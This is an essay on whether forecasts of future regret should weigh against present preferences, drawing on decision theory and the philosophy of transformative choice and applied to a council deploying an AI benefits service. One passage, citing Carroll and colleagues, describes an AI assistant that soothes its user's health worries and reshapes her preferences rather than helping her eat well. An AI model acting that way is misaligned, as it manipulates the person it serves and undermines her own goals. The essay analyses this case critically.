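# Should Predicted Future Regret Count Against Present Preferences in Decisions About Deploying AI?

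## What does it mean to count future regret against a present choice?

Predicted regret is a person's forecast, before making a choice, that they will later wish they had chosen otherwise. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long argued about whether such a forecast gives the person any reason to choose differently, mostly about personal decisions such as having a child or accepting a harsh medical treatment. The same question arises when people, companies and governments hand work to artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these decisions are hard to reverse, and living with AI systems may change what people want.

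In a hypothetical case, a city council can replace its benefits caseworkers, who decide claims for housing and income support, with an AI service. Residents favour the change now because they want quicker answers and a cheaper office, but the council has reason to expect that many of them will disapprove of it in ten years. By then the caseworkers will have found other jobs, and nobody at city hall will remember how to run the old office. The change would be irreversible in the everyday sense that bringing the caseworkers back, though possible, would cost so much that probably nobody would do it. Should the disapproval the council expects count against what residents want today?

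### Why the standard theory of choice gives no answer

The standard theory starts from preferences, which rank one outcome above another, all things considered. Utility is a number that measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the theory, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

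The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an example to show that the strength of preferences matters as well as their order. A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry but encumbered, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella would give her 4, while leaving it would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

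The same numbers illustrate a different difficulty. Suppose the walker has the first set of utilities at breakfast, when she decides, and expects to have the second by noon, when she is out walking. The formula gives an answer for each set but doesn't specify which set to use. Perhaps only the breakfast numbers count, because that is when she chooses, but this is a further principle and needs its own defence. So does the view that the noon numbers count, because that is when she will be living with the result, and so does any blend of the two.

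This hardly matters with umbrellas, but it matters a great deal in some of the decisions the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021). Many new parents report that their values changed when the child arrived, including some who had been fairly indifferent to having one. So a person can choose something she does not much want, knowing that she will want it once she has it. Pettigrew also gives the example of emigration, since research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that migrants' values move towards those of the society they join. In both cases the choice causes the change, so the person cannot wait for her preferences to settle before deciding. (Philosophers call an experience transformative if it changes someone's core preferences and also teaches her what she could not have known without it.) The AI service could similarly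 change the city's residents, who after ten years might care more about dealing with a human being, or less.

### Learning a fact and changing a preference

Some of the disapproval the council expects may involve no change of preference. Imagine a resident who supports the service because she thinks it will pay valid claims faster. In the third year, auditors find that it refuses many valid claims, and she turns against it. She still wants valid claims paid, but she has learned that the service is bad at paying them. In the formula, this changes her probabilities but not her utilities.

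Her neighbour's claims all go through without trouble, and he learns nothing new about the service. Over the years, though, he comes to think that someone in difficulty ought to be able to talk to a person, and he wants this for its own sake, even if payments take longer. This is a preference change in the strict sense, because his utilities have changed.

The standard theory covers the woman's case. If the council can foresee what the audit will find, it can count the wrongful refusals today and weigh them by residents' current preferences. It cannot do this with the neighbour's later complaint, because he currently sees little value in what he will come to miss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same distinction for AI assistants. An assistant can account for changes that come from learning by aiming at what its user would want with better information. That approach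 does not settle how the assistant should help someone whose well-informed preferences themselves change, through slow drift, deliberate effort or some upheaval.

Future regret often comes from both new information and new preferences. A man whose brother loses his flat after a wrongful refusal has learned one fact about the service's errors, but he may also become unable to tolerate automated decisions of any kind, which is far more than that fact supports. A forecast that "many residents will disapprove" leaves it unclear how much of the disapproval will come from each source.

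### Regret, disappointment and remorse

People regret a choice when they think a different one would have turned out better, and they are disappointed when the outcome is worse than they expected. In *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Howard gives the example of someone who is disappointed that a lottery ticket lost and regrets having bought it. In the council's case, residents can have grounds for one without the other. If the AI service falls short of the supplier's promises but still does better than the old office, they have grounds for disappointment but not regret. If it does exactly what the supplier promised, they may still wish they had kept the caseworkers.

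Some experimental evidence supports treating regret and disappointment as separate emotions. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reviews a study in which participants recalled either intense regret or intense disappointment and rated their feelings on a nine-point scale. Those recalling regret reported a stronger tendency to kick themselves (7.11 against 5.16) and to correct their mistake (6.80 against 4.89), while those recalling disappointment felt more powerless (7.08 against 5.84). In other studies, which held a bad result fixed and varied how it came about, participants ascribed more regret to people who had chosen it and more disappointment to people who had got it from a random procedure. Regretful customers of a service also switched to another provider, while disappointed ones complained and told others. The recall ratings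 are weaker evidence than the behaviour, because the researchers told participants which emotion to remember, and part of the gap may only reflect how people use the two words. The two emotions also overlap considerably, since even participants recalling disappointment rated the tendency to kick themselves above the middle of the scale.

Remorse is about having done something morally wrong. In another of Howard's examples, a parent bets his child's college fund at a casino and quadruples it. Remorse is fitting because he was wrong to take the risk, but regret seems out of place because it would be odd for him to want to give the money back. Remorse without regret could also be fitting for councillors who hid a bad trial result to win the vote, if the AI service then turned out very well.

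Philosophers disagree about how broadly to understand regret. *An encompassing account of regret* (Richardson 2025) describes it as the discomfort a person feels when things seem worse, given something she values, than they might have been. The person need not have made a mistake or even done anything; one can regret that humans are mortal. *Regret* (Lewis 2025), a review of Paddy McQueen's 2024 book on regret, sets out McQueen's much narrower view. For McQueen, regret is fitting only towards one's own mistaken decisions, and a decision is mistaken only if it was unjustified given one's values and the easily available information at the time.

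The dispute affects what the council can properly predict. Consider a woman who moves to the city in the eighth year and took no part in the decision. On Richardson's view she can regret it, while on McQueen's she can be sad or dismayed about it, but regret would not fit. On McQueen's view, regret would also not fit the councillors who voted for the change if they decided well by their own values and the evidence they had, even if things went badly afterwards.

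McQueen holds that regret moves people to decide better next time. Lewis objects that it first moves them to undo what they did. Someone who regrets a tattoo, for example, wants it removed, and only then thinks about future tattoos. If Lewis is right, people who regret an irreversible choice can't do what their regret first moves them to do, and can at most limit the damage.

### Three things that "future regret" can mean

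Someone who warns the council that residents "will regret it" might be predicting a painful feeling, a preference that things had gone otherwise, or a judgement that the choice was wrong. These often occur together, so one word is usually enough for all three, but they sometimes occur separately.

A person can have the feeling of regret without preferring to have chosen differently. Richardson discusses the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who is content with his career and has no wish to go back and choose again, but feels a sense of loss when he pictures the life he might have had as a doctor or a poet. Setiya hesitates to call this feeling regret, but Richardson would count it as regret, at least in part.

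That wish is central to what Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, calls "all-in regret". A person with all-in regret prefers that the past had been different, and would act on that preference if she could. She can feel this without thinking that she judged badly. Howard imagines having a lottery ticket with a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars and selling it to a butcher for $20. The ticket is worth $10 on average, so the sale is sensible. Then the ticket wins. The seller still thinks the sale was the right decision given the odds, but dearly wishes it had not happened.

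A person can, in turn, make the judgement without having the wish. Wallace's main example is a young mother whose decision to conceive was unjustified when she made it. She can still think it was unjustified, but she cannot wish she had decided otherwise, because she loves her child, who would then not exist. The judgement can also come without any feeling. Richardson observes that people who feel nothing often still truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether they regret something, because it was regrettable.

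Using separate terms is therefore safer. "Regret" is the wish, after the event, that one had chosen otherwise, and it is usually painful. "Later disapproval" is the judgement, by a future self or by future people, that an earlier choice was wrong, whether or not that judgement is painful. (A "self" here is a person as they are at one time, with the preferences they have then.) The council foresees later disapproval. Residents could disapprove calmly in ten years. Some might think the decision was wrong but not want it reversed, because they have arranged their lives around its results.

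A person can predict any of this without feeling anything now. Howard contrasts predicted regret with dread. A person dreads something only if she already thinks badly of it, but she can predict that she will regret a choice while seeing nothing wrong with it now. Howard also distinguishes wanting not to regret what one does from wanting not to do what one will regret. Therapy or antidepressants might satisfy the first want, but the second calls for a different choice. A council that cared only about sparing residents the unpleasant feeling could run a good publicity campaign in the ninth year instead of choosing differently.

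In machine learning, "regret" has a different meaning. It is the amount by which an algorithm's payoff falls short of the payoff of the best single action in hindsight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a precise definition.

### Who is choosing, and for whom

Arguments about future regret usually begin with a person choosing for herself, who will live with the result and remember having chosen it. Howard points out that even a patient who cannot imagine what she will be like after a gruelling treatment knows that there will be a "me" who looks back on the decision. This is part of why people think such decisions should stay with the patient. Howard notes that if figures on how often other patients regret a treatment were enough to settle the matter, a doctor, a judge or a legislator could decide just as well on her behalf.

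An AI system choosing for a user has no such stake in the outcome, and it can also change the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A human friend could face the same puzzle about which Alice to obey. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. The earlier Alice might have found this horrifying. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if preferences form through interaction with an AI system, the system helps produce the signals it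 then tries to satisfy. A prediction that Alice won't regret a choice is therefore much weaker reassurance from a system that can prevent the regret by changing her than it would be from a friend.

When a laboratory or a government chooses for a whole society, those who want the change now and those who will disapprove of it later are partly different people, since in ten years some residents will have died or moved away and others will have arrived. Adding up their preferences is hard even in principle. If utility measures only each person's own preferences, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there is no clear sense in which a utility of 10 for Alice equals a utility of 10 for Bob. A version of this problem may also arise between one person's earlier and later selves, although they at least share memories. If a decision leads to lock-in, where values or institutions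 become very hard to change, it also binds people who are not yet born.

For these reasons, an argument can work for one kind of decider and fail for another. An emigrant can reasonably say, "It's my life, and I'll take the risk of regretting it," but a council cannot say this about its residents, nor an AI assistant about its user. Pettigrew suggests that a person may owe something to her past selves because their sacrifices put her where she is. It is less clear that a newcomer to the city owes anything to the residents who voted before she came. Some people who will live with the council's decision had no say in it, and this is a serious complaint against the council. The emigrant's later self had no say either, but whether she has the same complaint depends on how much a person's later self is like another person, which philosophers dispute.

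## When is predicted regret a reason against a choice?

Predicted regret can influence people's decisions, and Howard considers three medical examples to find out whether it can also justify them. Some parents hesitate to vaccinate their children, and studies suggest they expect to feel worse if the vaccine causes harm than if not vaccinating causes equally serious harm. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, warns that many women bitterly regret their abortions while few regret having their babies. Patients whose lymphoma has returned often accept very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own stem cells, because they think death is the only alternative. The treatment weakens the immune system so much that they may spend the first month of recovery in isolation, and a significant number later say they would not agree to it again. Miles Little, who studied these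 patients, proposed that doctors should raise the possibility of regret before treatment.

### The pain of regret

Regret is painful, which is a reason to avoid it even when it isn't sensible. Howard imagines someone choosing between a secure job and a place on a reality show. If the options are otherwise about equal, the prospect of lifelong nagging regret at passing up the show could settle the choice, even if she now thinks the regret would be silly.

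In weightier decisions the pain of regret rarely matters this much. Suppose a parent believes that refusing a vaccine is three times as likely to leave her child seriously ill as accepting it, but expects five times as much regret if the vaccine is the cause. Let an illness count as 100 units of harm, and her regret over an illness after refusing as r units. For every illness after vaccination there are three after refusal, so the harm is 100 + 5r from vaccinating and 300 + 3r from refusing. Refusing does less harm only if r is more than 100, which means that the parent must count her own regret as worse than her child's illness. Howard goes further and thinks that the parent's future pain should not even break a tie here. The abortion argument doesn't depend on pain either, because campaigners mean that a woman who is inclined to have an abortion is making a mistake, not that the pain of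 regret should settle a close decision.

Regret theory is economists' formal version of the idea that regret itself makes a person worse off. To choose between options A and B, a person considers each way the world might turn out and the gap between the value A and B would give her in that case. A function, Q, turns each gap into a number. She prefers A to B if the sum of Q(value of A − value of B), weighted by the probabilities, is above zero. If Q left every gap unchanged, this would be ordinary expected utility theory. Regret theory instead assumes that large gaps count for disproportionately more, so that one regret of 20 is worse than two regrets of 10.

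This can produce strange preferences. Here are three bets on the weather, with sun, cloud and rain equally likely:

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Bet B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Bet C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

All three are worth 20 on average. Suppose a gap of 10 counts as 1 and a gap of 20 counts as 3. Bet A falls behind B by 10 in sun and in cloud but beats it by 20 in rain. The total is −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so she prefers A to B. The same sum makes her prefer B to C, and C to A. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden, the economists most closely associated with the theory, show that under a generalised version, a person with circular preferences like these would not get stuck in an endless cycle. A trader could not bankrupt her by repeatedly charging a small fee to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A.

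Economists still disagree about whether regret theory is a guide to good choices or only a description of actual ones. Either way, it covers only part of the problem here, because the person's utilities stay the same. She regrets bet A because she has seen the weather, not because she now wants something different.

### Regret as a sign of a mistake

Howard borrows from the philosopher Kate Greasley the example of a car that 80% of its buyers regret buying. If your tastes are like theirs, you will probably regret it too, and you would be foolish to ignore this. But the reason not to buy the car is whatever makes people regret it. If it loses its resale value quickly and you had overlooked that, that counts against buying it. If you had already allowed for the loss, or don't care about resale value, the other buyers' regret should make no difference to you.

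Howard's general rule, the Transparency of Regret Principle, is that predicted regret counts against a decision only so far as it points to something the chooser already treats as a consideration against it. This prevents double counting. If most cities that bought a certain AI service for benefits claims now regret it, a council considering the same service should hesitate even before it knows why. Once the council has traced the regret to rising licence fees and included those fees in its own budget, the regret gives it no additional reason not to buy.

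The principle works less well when a choice will change what the chooser cares about. Howard once tasted a delicious, very expensive wine and could no longer enjoy the cheap wine she used to like. She regrets tasting it but doesn't think she made a mistake, because the risk was reasonable. She takes a more serious example from the philosopher Jennifer Morton, in which students who are the first in their families to attend university may lose some of their closeness to the people they grew up with. Like McQueen, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson think that regret fits only avoidable mistakes, since its function is to make people act differently in future. Howard replies that people can also learn to act differently by living with the results of a choice that was reasonable when they made it.

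If Howard is right, someone can have warranted regret that points to nothing she cares about today. The Transparency of Regret Principle gives such regret no weight. Under the principle, a resident who will come to want a human caseworker for its own sake has no reason to count his later complaint now. But a person may already care whether her later preferences are satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. She could then accept the principle and still count the regret, since it would point to something she cares about. So the principle doesn't settle the main question, which is whether she ought to care now about preferences she does not yet have.

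### Reasoning from regret in the medical cases

People often expect to regret every option, so Howard dismisses the simplest way to use predicted regret, which is to reject any option one expects to regret. Buying a house and renting one are both expensive and stressful, so the regret someone expects from buying can't by itself justify renting.

The parents in the vaccination studies seem to compare how strongly they would regret harm from the vaccine and harm from the disease. Howard thinks this comparison fails whether it is read as a forecast or as a value judgment. If a parent is forecasting a feeling, she cannot know what her regret would be like, because she has never had a gravely ill child and the experience might change her. If she means that harm from the vaccine would be more regrettable, she is only restating her present values. The objection to the forecast seems too strong,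 since she could ask parents whose children were harmed by the vaccine or the disease. But their answers would tell her mainly about parents' feelings, and the decision should depend on the child's health.

Comparing how likely regret is under each option avoids some of these problems. A pregnant woman could look at how often women in her position regretted an abortion and how often they regretted continuing the pregnancy. She would not have to imagine either life, and she would be less likely to overestimate her future regret, as people commonly do. Howard treats the case as hypothetical because research has not supported the claim that a substantial number of women regret their abortions. Even if the figures did support it, they would be hard to trust, because social norms affect what people admit. Admitting regret about having a child may be much harder than admitting regret about an abortion.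 An average may also be a poor guide to how any one woman would feel.

Howard's most serious complaint is that such a decision is impersonal. But a patient who consults survival rates also relies on other people's experience, and the decision is still hers. The complaint is even weaker when applied to a city council, whose decisions ought to be fairly impersonal.

Howard thinks regret is most useful in the chemotherapy case. A patient who has already had milder chemotherapy may believe she knows what pain to expect. Then she hears that others regretted the treatment even though it was meant to save their lives. She asks herself how bad it would have to be for her to feel the same, and realises that she cannot put a value on it in advance. She becomes aware of how little she knows and how far the treatment might change her priorities, but she does not add a penalty for extra pain. Palliative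 care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, may begin to look like a real alternative.

This advice is sensible, but it requires little of her. If the patient thinks again and still wants the treatment, the forecast gives her no further reason to refuse it, and Howard gives no way to measure how much her priorities should shift. Little's findings also come from a small group who had the treatment. To know whether their regret counts against it, the patient would also need to hear from people who refused it, some of whom may have regretted refusing.

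### Should a person defer to her later preferences?

On a more ambitious view, a person should adopt now the preferences she can see she will reasonably have later. Harman (2009) examines this view in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* through cases of gladness, the opposite of regret. In her sense, being glad of a choice means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, whether or not one feels happy.

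One evening Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She saw that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. The parents of a deaf baby could reason the same way about whether to get him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve. These parents have deaf friends whose deafness has shaped their characters and friendships, and who do not wish their own parents could have prevented it. The parents foresee that if they decline the implant, they will love the deaf adult their son becomes and be glad of their decision, so by this reasoning they should decline it. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could also argue that she should conceive now, because she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks that both of these arguments are bad, but that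 it is difficult to say how they differ from the argument about the paper.

Her explanation starts from a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer that something be true. Suppose she also reasonably believes that she will be no worse placed then to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. Under the principle, she should already prefer that it be true. (This applies to someone who has settled on a choice and wants to justify it, since otherwise she cannot predict which preference she will have.)

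Reflection for Desires is modeled on a principle about beliefs. If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably have a certain degree of confidence in a claim, and that she will not be in a worse position to judge the evidence, she should have that degree of confidence now. If she knew that tomorrow, with a better forecast, she would be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, it would be odd to be only 40% confident today. Her later self is in effect an expert on the question, so she should defer to that self's judgment. Reflection for Desires extends this deference to what she will want.

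Harman holds that the parents' later gladness is reasonable, and rejects the attempt to rescue the principle by saying that love has warped their judgement. The parents can accept that things would have gone better with the implant and still reasonably not wish that their son had become a very different person. The same is true of the teenage mother, whose case is much like Wallace's.

According to Harman, the comparison with beliefs fails here because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and this changes between the two dates. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. Before she conceives, the fourteen-year-old has no child to love, so she lacks what will later make her preference reasonable. Similarly, the parents of the baby do not yet love the adult he will become. A preference can therefore be unreasonable now and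 reasonable later, even if nobody has learned anything in between.

Harman's view of the implant is controversial because she thinks that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear, which many deaf people deny. Her argument against the principle requires only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer declining the implant. The teenager's case supports the same conclusion without any claim about deafness.

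Gladness is evidence for a choice when the chooser will be glad because the choice was better. Harman should have worked on the paper because it was the better way to spend the evening, and she would be glad for the same reason. She thinks most everyday cases are like this. Gladness is no longer evidence for the choice if the chooser can see that it will be unreasonable, or that it will come from misleading information, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

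### Choices that look right, or wrong, either way

The fourteen-year-old's argument supports waiting as well as conceiving now. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, love him, and be glad she waited. Harman agrees that an argument for two incompatible conclusions must be flawed, but doesn't think this diagnosis goes deep enough. Someone could make the weaker claim instead that later gladness shows a choice to be reasonable, though not required. Both options would then be reasonable, but Harman thinks it plainly unreasonable for the girl to conceive now, when her life will go so much better if she waits.

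Comparing how glad the person would be after each choice does not help either, because the worse choice can bring more gladness. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is just about managing. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child and could not bear the thought of it not existing. If she doesn't have the child, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence.

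Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks the mistake is instead to look at the attitudes that follow from only one option, and that people make it even when no attachment is involved. If the alternative to working on the paper had been an evening with an old friend, Harman might have been glad either way, so her gladness about the paper would not have shown that it was the better choice. On Howard's rule, predicted attitudes justify an action if the person affected would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret the alternative.

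Howard is mainly interested in choices people make for others, especially children. She retells a story about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family, whose father broke his legs when he was a boy so that he would walk comically. As an old man he blessed his father for it. A father who considered only this gratitude would go ahead, but the son would also be glad to have grown up with sound legs, and that gladness would undoubtedly be reasonable. His gratitude for the injury might instead be an adaptive preference, one that people form unconsciously to cope with having fewer options. The father therefore has more reason to leave his son's legs alone. In the case of the implant, Howard thinks the child could reasonably be glad whichever way his parents decide, so they must decide on grounds other than his future attitudes, though this doesn't mean both choices are equally good.

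Harman had considered a rule much like Howard's and left it open. She was unsure whether there are "reasonable aversions", the reverse of love, which would make it reasonable to wish one had not done what was best. She could not find a clear example. Someone who underwent torture to save her child's life, for instance, would surely not regret it. Howard's chemotherapy patients may be closer to an example. If the treatment was best for some of those who say they would now refuse it, their ordeal might have given them such an aversion.

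Other choices lead to regret either way. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, she will acquire higher literary standards, find that the novel falls short of them, and wish she hadn't written it. If she does not write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-frustrating. Under Howard's rule, Cheragh cannot decide on the basis of these regrets and must look for other reasons.

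Pettigrew takes the more radical view that regret was never the right thing to look at. In one of his examples, a reader has no present preference between a novel about two friends and a novel about a large group of friends. The first would cheer him up by reminding him of his closest friendship, but he would wish he had read the second. The second would make him miserable, because his own friends have scattered, but he would still be glad he hadn't read the first. Suppose that after reading the first, he would rate having read it 8 and having read the second 9, while after reading the second, he would rate having read it 3 and having read the first 2. He would regret only the first choice. Pettigrew still recommends it, because a reader who rates his actual situation at 8 is better off than one who rates his at 3. On this view, the only ratings that matter are those each later self gives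 to the life he actually has.

This depends on comparing the strength of one possible self's preferences with another's, which is disputed. If the comparison makes sense, the example seems right. After ten years with the AI service, most residents might be fairly satisfied but wish they had kept the caseworkers. Had the council kept the caseworkers, the same residents might have been thoroughly dissatisfied but still glad not to have the AI. They would then regret the change even though, by their own judgment, they would have been worse off without it. The council cannot tell from a forecast of regret alone whether to expect this.

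### When only information changes

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a much stricter maxim, that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. He names it after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. His formal version, Desire Reflection, requires that an option's desirability to someone now equal the average desirability she expects it to have for her later.

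This rule still allows tastes to change. Someone may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she breaks the rule if she prefers today to have a banana for tomorrow's lunch and knows that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that same lunch. Arntzenius gives the example of a customer with a regular order for orange juice. She would pay 10 cents today to switch the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, and she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to switch it back. She would spend 20 cents and still get the juice. Arntzenius admits that if she sees this coming, she can refuse to pay the first 10 cents, but he still finds such foreseeable reversals deeply worrying.

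Piaf's maxim seems too demanding as a general rule. Cheragh could not follow it whatever she did, and it is hard to see why that should make her irrational. Pettigrew's reader could follow it only by choosing the book that would make him miserable.

The rest of Arntzenius's argument needs only a weaker principle, that reversals should not come merely from learning new facts. He asks us to imagine a friend who starts with our beliefs and utilities and then learns more. The friend may advise us how to act but may not tell us what he has learned. Surely we should take his advice, and a future self who differs from us only in being better informed is just like this friend. The argument is persuasive because it assumes that the friend wants the same things we do. So it supports deferring to the resident whom the audit will turn against the AI service, but not to her neighbour, whose values will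 simply change.

Arntzenius uses the weaker principle against evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Mary can take box A alone, or boxes A and B together. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected her to take only A, and otherwise it is empty. By this theory, taking only A is worth $9 on average and taking both is worth $2, so Mary types "A" into a computer. Before anyone acts on her instruction, she sees inside the boxes. Whatever she finds, taking both would bring her $1 more, so she will now prefer both, and she could have foreseen this. Arntzenius thinks this foreseeable reversal counts against the theory. Not everyone accepts this objection. The post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that, under suitable conditions, a person whose beliefs obey a reflection principle will also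 have desires that obey one.

In other cases, choosing an option gives the chooser evidence against it. Suppose a good predictor has hidden money in whichever of two boxes she expects you not to open. As soon as you settle on the left-hand box, you have reason to think the money is in the other one, and the same happens if you change your mind. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce argues against Arntzenius that people in situations like this can rationally choose what they know they will regret, as long as they do what has the highest expected utility given all their evidence about what their acts are likely to cause. If Joyce is right, foreseeable regret need not be a sign of error, even when it involves no change of preference.

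### Is regret better evidence than gladness?

Attachment and adaptation make people glad of both good and bad choices, so their gladness is weak evidence that they chose well. Howard cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's remark that a parent who cannot imagine life without her child has shown only that she finds it hard to imagine, not that having the child was good for her. Regret has to overcome attachment and adaptation, so Howard suggests that when people consistently regret something, they may well be responding to something seriously wrong with it.

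Regret can be much stronger evidence that a choice was bad than gladness is that it was good. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95% of people who make a good choice are glad of it, as are 70% of people who make a bad one, and that the rest regret it. If you start with 50% confidence that a choice was good, one person's gladness should raise that to about 58%, whereas one person's regret should raise your confidence that it was bad to about 86%.

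Howard adds that psychologists have done little to investigate this asymmetry, so the real figures might look quite different. Regret also has causes unrelated to whether the choice was good. Someone who made a sensible decision may have been unlucky. Others would regret either choice, like Howard's example of Milo in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out when he is at school and longs to be in when he is out. Some communities may also expect people to say that they regret certain choices, and punish them socially if they don't. And if reasonable aversions exist, they would make regret misleading in the same way that love makes gladness misleading. So regret is probably better evidence than gladness where people have no particular motive to report it and where those who chose differently do not also regret their choice.

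### Refusing a service that most recipients regret

Suppose 80% of people who have had a certain treatment regret it, and a patient who seems no different from them asks for it. Her doctor could argue that he should refuse because she will probably regret the treatment, regret is fairly good evidence that something is wrong with it, and he should not help people do things they will come to see as bad for them.

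Lawmakers and judges have used such arguments. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion. In the opinion, which Howard quotes, Justice Anthony Kennedy admitted that the Court had no reliable data on regret but found it "unexceptionable to conclude" that some women regret their abortions. He added that the state had an interest in ensuring that such a serious choice was well informed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in her dissent that the Court had taken the choice away from women instead of requiring doctors to inform them properly.

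Even setting aside the charge of paternalism, the doctor's argument is incomplete because he knows how recipients feel about the treatment but not how people feel after being refused it. If 90% of those refused regret going without, turning the patient away makes regret more likely than treating her does. By Howard's rule, he would need evidence that she would regret having the treatment and would be glad he had refused it. He would also have to consider the 20% of recipients who do not regret the treatment, since a general policy of refusal sacrifices their interests to spare the others.

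The charge of paternalism is that the doctor overrides a competent adult for her own good. Howard developed her rule for parents, whose authority to decide for a small child is not usually in doubt, and she deliberately sets aside the question of who has that authority. For an adult patient, that question comes first. Even an accurate prediction may not entitle the doctor to act on it, and he can't rely on the patient's later thanks to justify overriding her. Howard discusses the philosopher John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock therapy that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Rawls holds that the patient's later approval does nothing to justify the treatment. Howard thinks he dismisses that approval too quickly, since the patient might come to have good reasons of her own for it. But someone who shapes another person's values by refusing her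 request can't simply point to those values as proof that the refusal was right.

Whether predicted regret counts against a treatment depends largely on what causes the regret. If recipients regret the treatment because of a side effect that nobody mentioned to them, the doctor can tell the patient about it and let her decide. Little proposed something close to this for chemotherapy. Howard notes that even rational persuasion can be insulting or paternalistic when nobody has asked for it, but it leaves the choice with the patient. If recipients regret the treatment because their values have changed, the only overlooked fact the doctor can give her is how likely her own values are to change. If he refused to treat her, he would be putting the values she may come to have above the ones she has now, and it is not obvious why he should decide between them.

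If a council rejected the AI service because residents would come to regret it, the majority who want the service might make the same charge of paternalism. The charge is weaker here because residents who prefer a human caseworker cannot keep one once the council has closed the office, whereas a patient who has the treatment leaves other patients free to refuse it. Rejecting the service would therefore protect these residents from their neighbours' choice, as well as protecting the majority from its own.

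## How can someone choose when the result cannot be imagined beforehand?

Howard's chemotherapy patients could not tell before treatment how bad it would be or how much it would change their priorities. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that many of life's biggest decisions are like theirs, and that people can't make them rationally in the way they usually try to.

*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes a one-time offer of a painless bite that would turn you into a vampire for good. You would gain immortal strength and new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink the blood of farm animals. All your friends have already accepted. They say they would never go back and that they can't explain why to a mere human.

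The bite would meet both conditions for a transformative experience. It would be epistemically transformative, because you can learn what being a vampire is like only by becoming one. Paul compares this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary has read everything there is to know about light and the eye, but she still learns something when she first sees red. The bite would also be personally transformative, because it would deeply change what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. A first taste of durian, a fruit that some people love and others find revolting, is epistemically transformative but leaves people much as they were. Paul thinks having a first child usually transforms people in both ways.

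### Why Paul thinks imagination fails

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) considers a couple deciding whether to have their first child. As guides for prospective parents recommend, they imagine what their lives would be like with and without a child. To choose rationally when deciding this way, they must give each outcome at least a rough value, based mainly on what it would be like for them. But people who have never had a child cannot know what having one is like, so the couple cannot give that outcome a value. Paul concludes that they cannot rationally choose on this basis either to have a child or to remain childless, since both choices require comparing the two lives.

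Paul would accept rough estimates, but she thinks the couple cannot make even those. Before Mary leaves her room, she doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew it would frighten her, she would not know how intense the fear would be.

People also have reasons that do not depend on what parenthood is like, such as wanting to pass on their genes or worrying about overpopulation. Paul answers that the experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh them. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) defends her on this point but reports that others disagree. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, for example, thinks such choices should rest on what is objectively valuable and fits a person's past commitments, whatever the experience is like.

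The argument also assumes that rationality depends partly on how a person reasons. Pettigrew imagines someone who takes an umbrella only because Mary Poppins would. Some theorists would say that he chose rationally if taking it was his best option, however silly his reasoning. Paul's couple could also choose rationally by that standard, though they might not be able to tell that they had. The standard wouldn't help them much, since they want to know how to decide.

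### Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions

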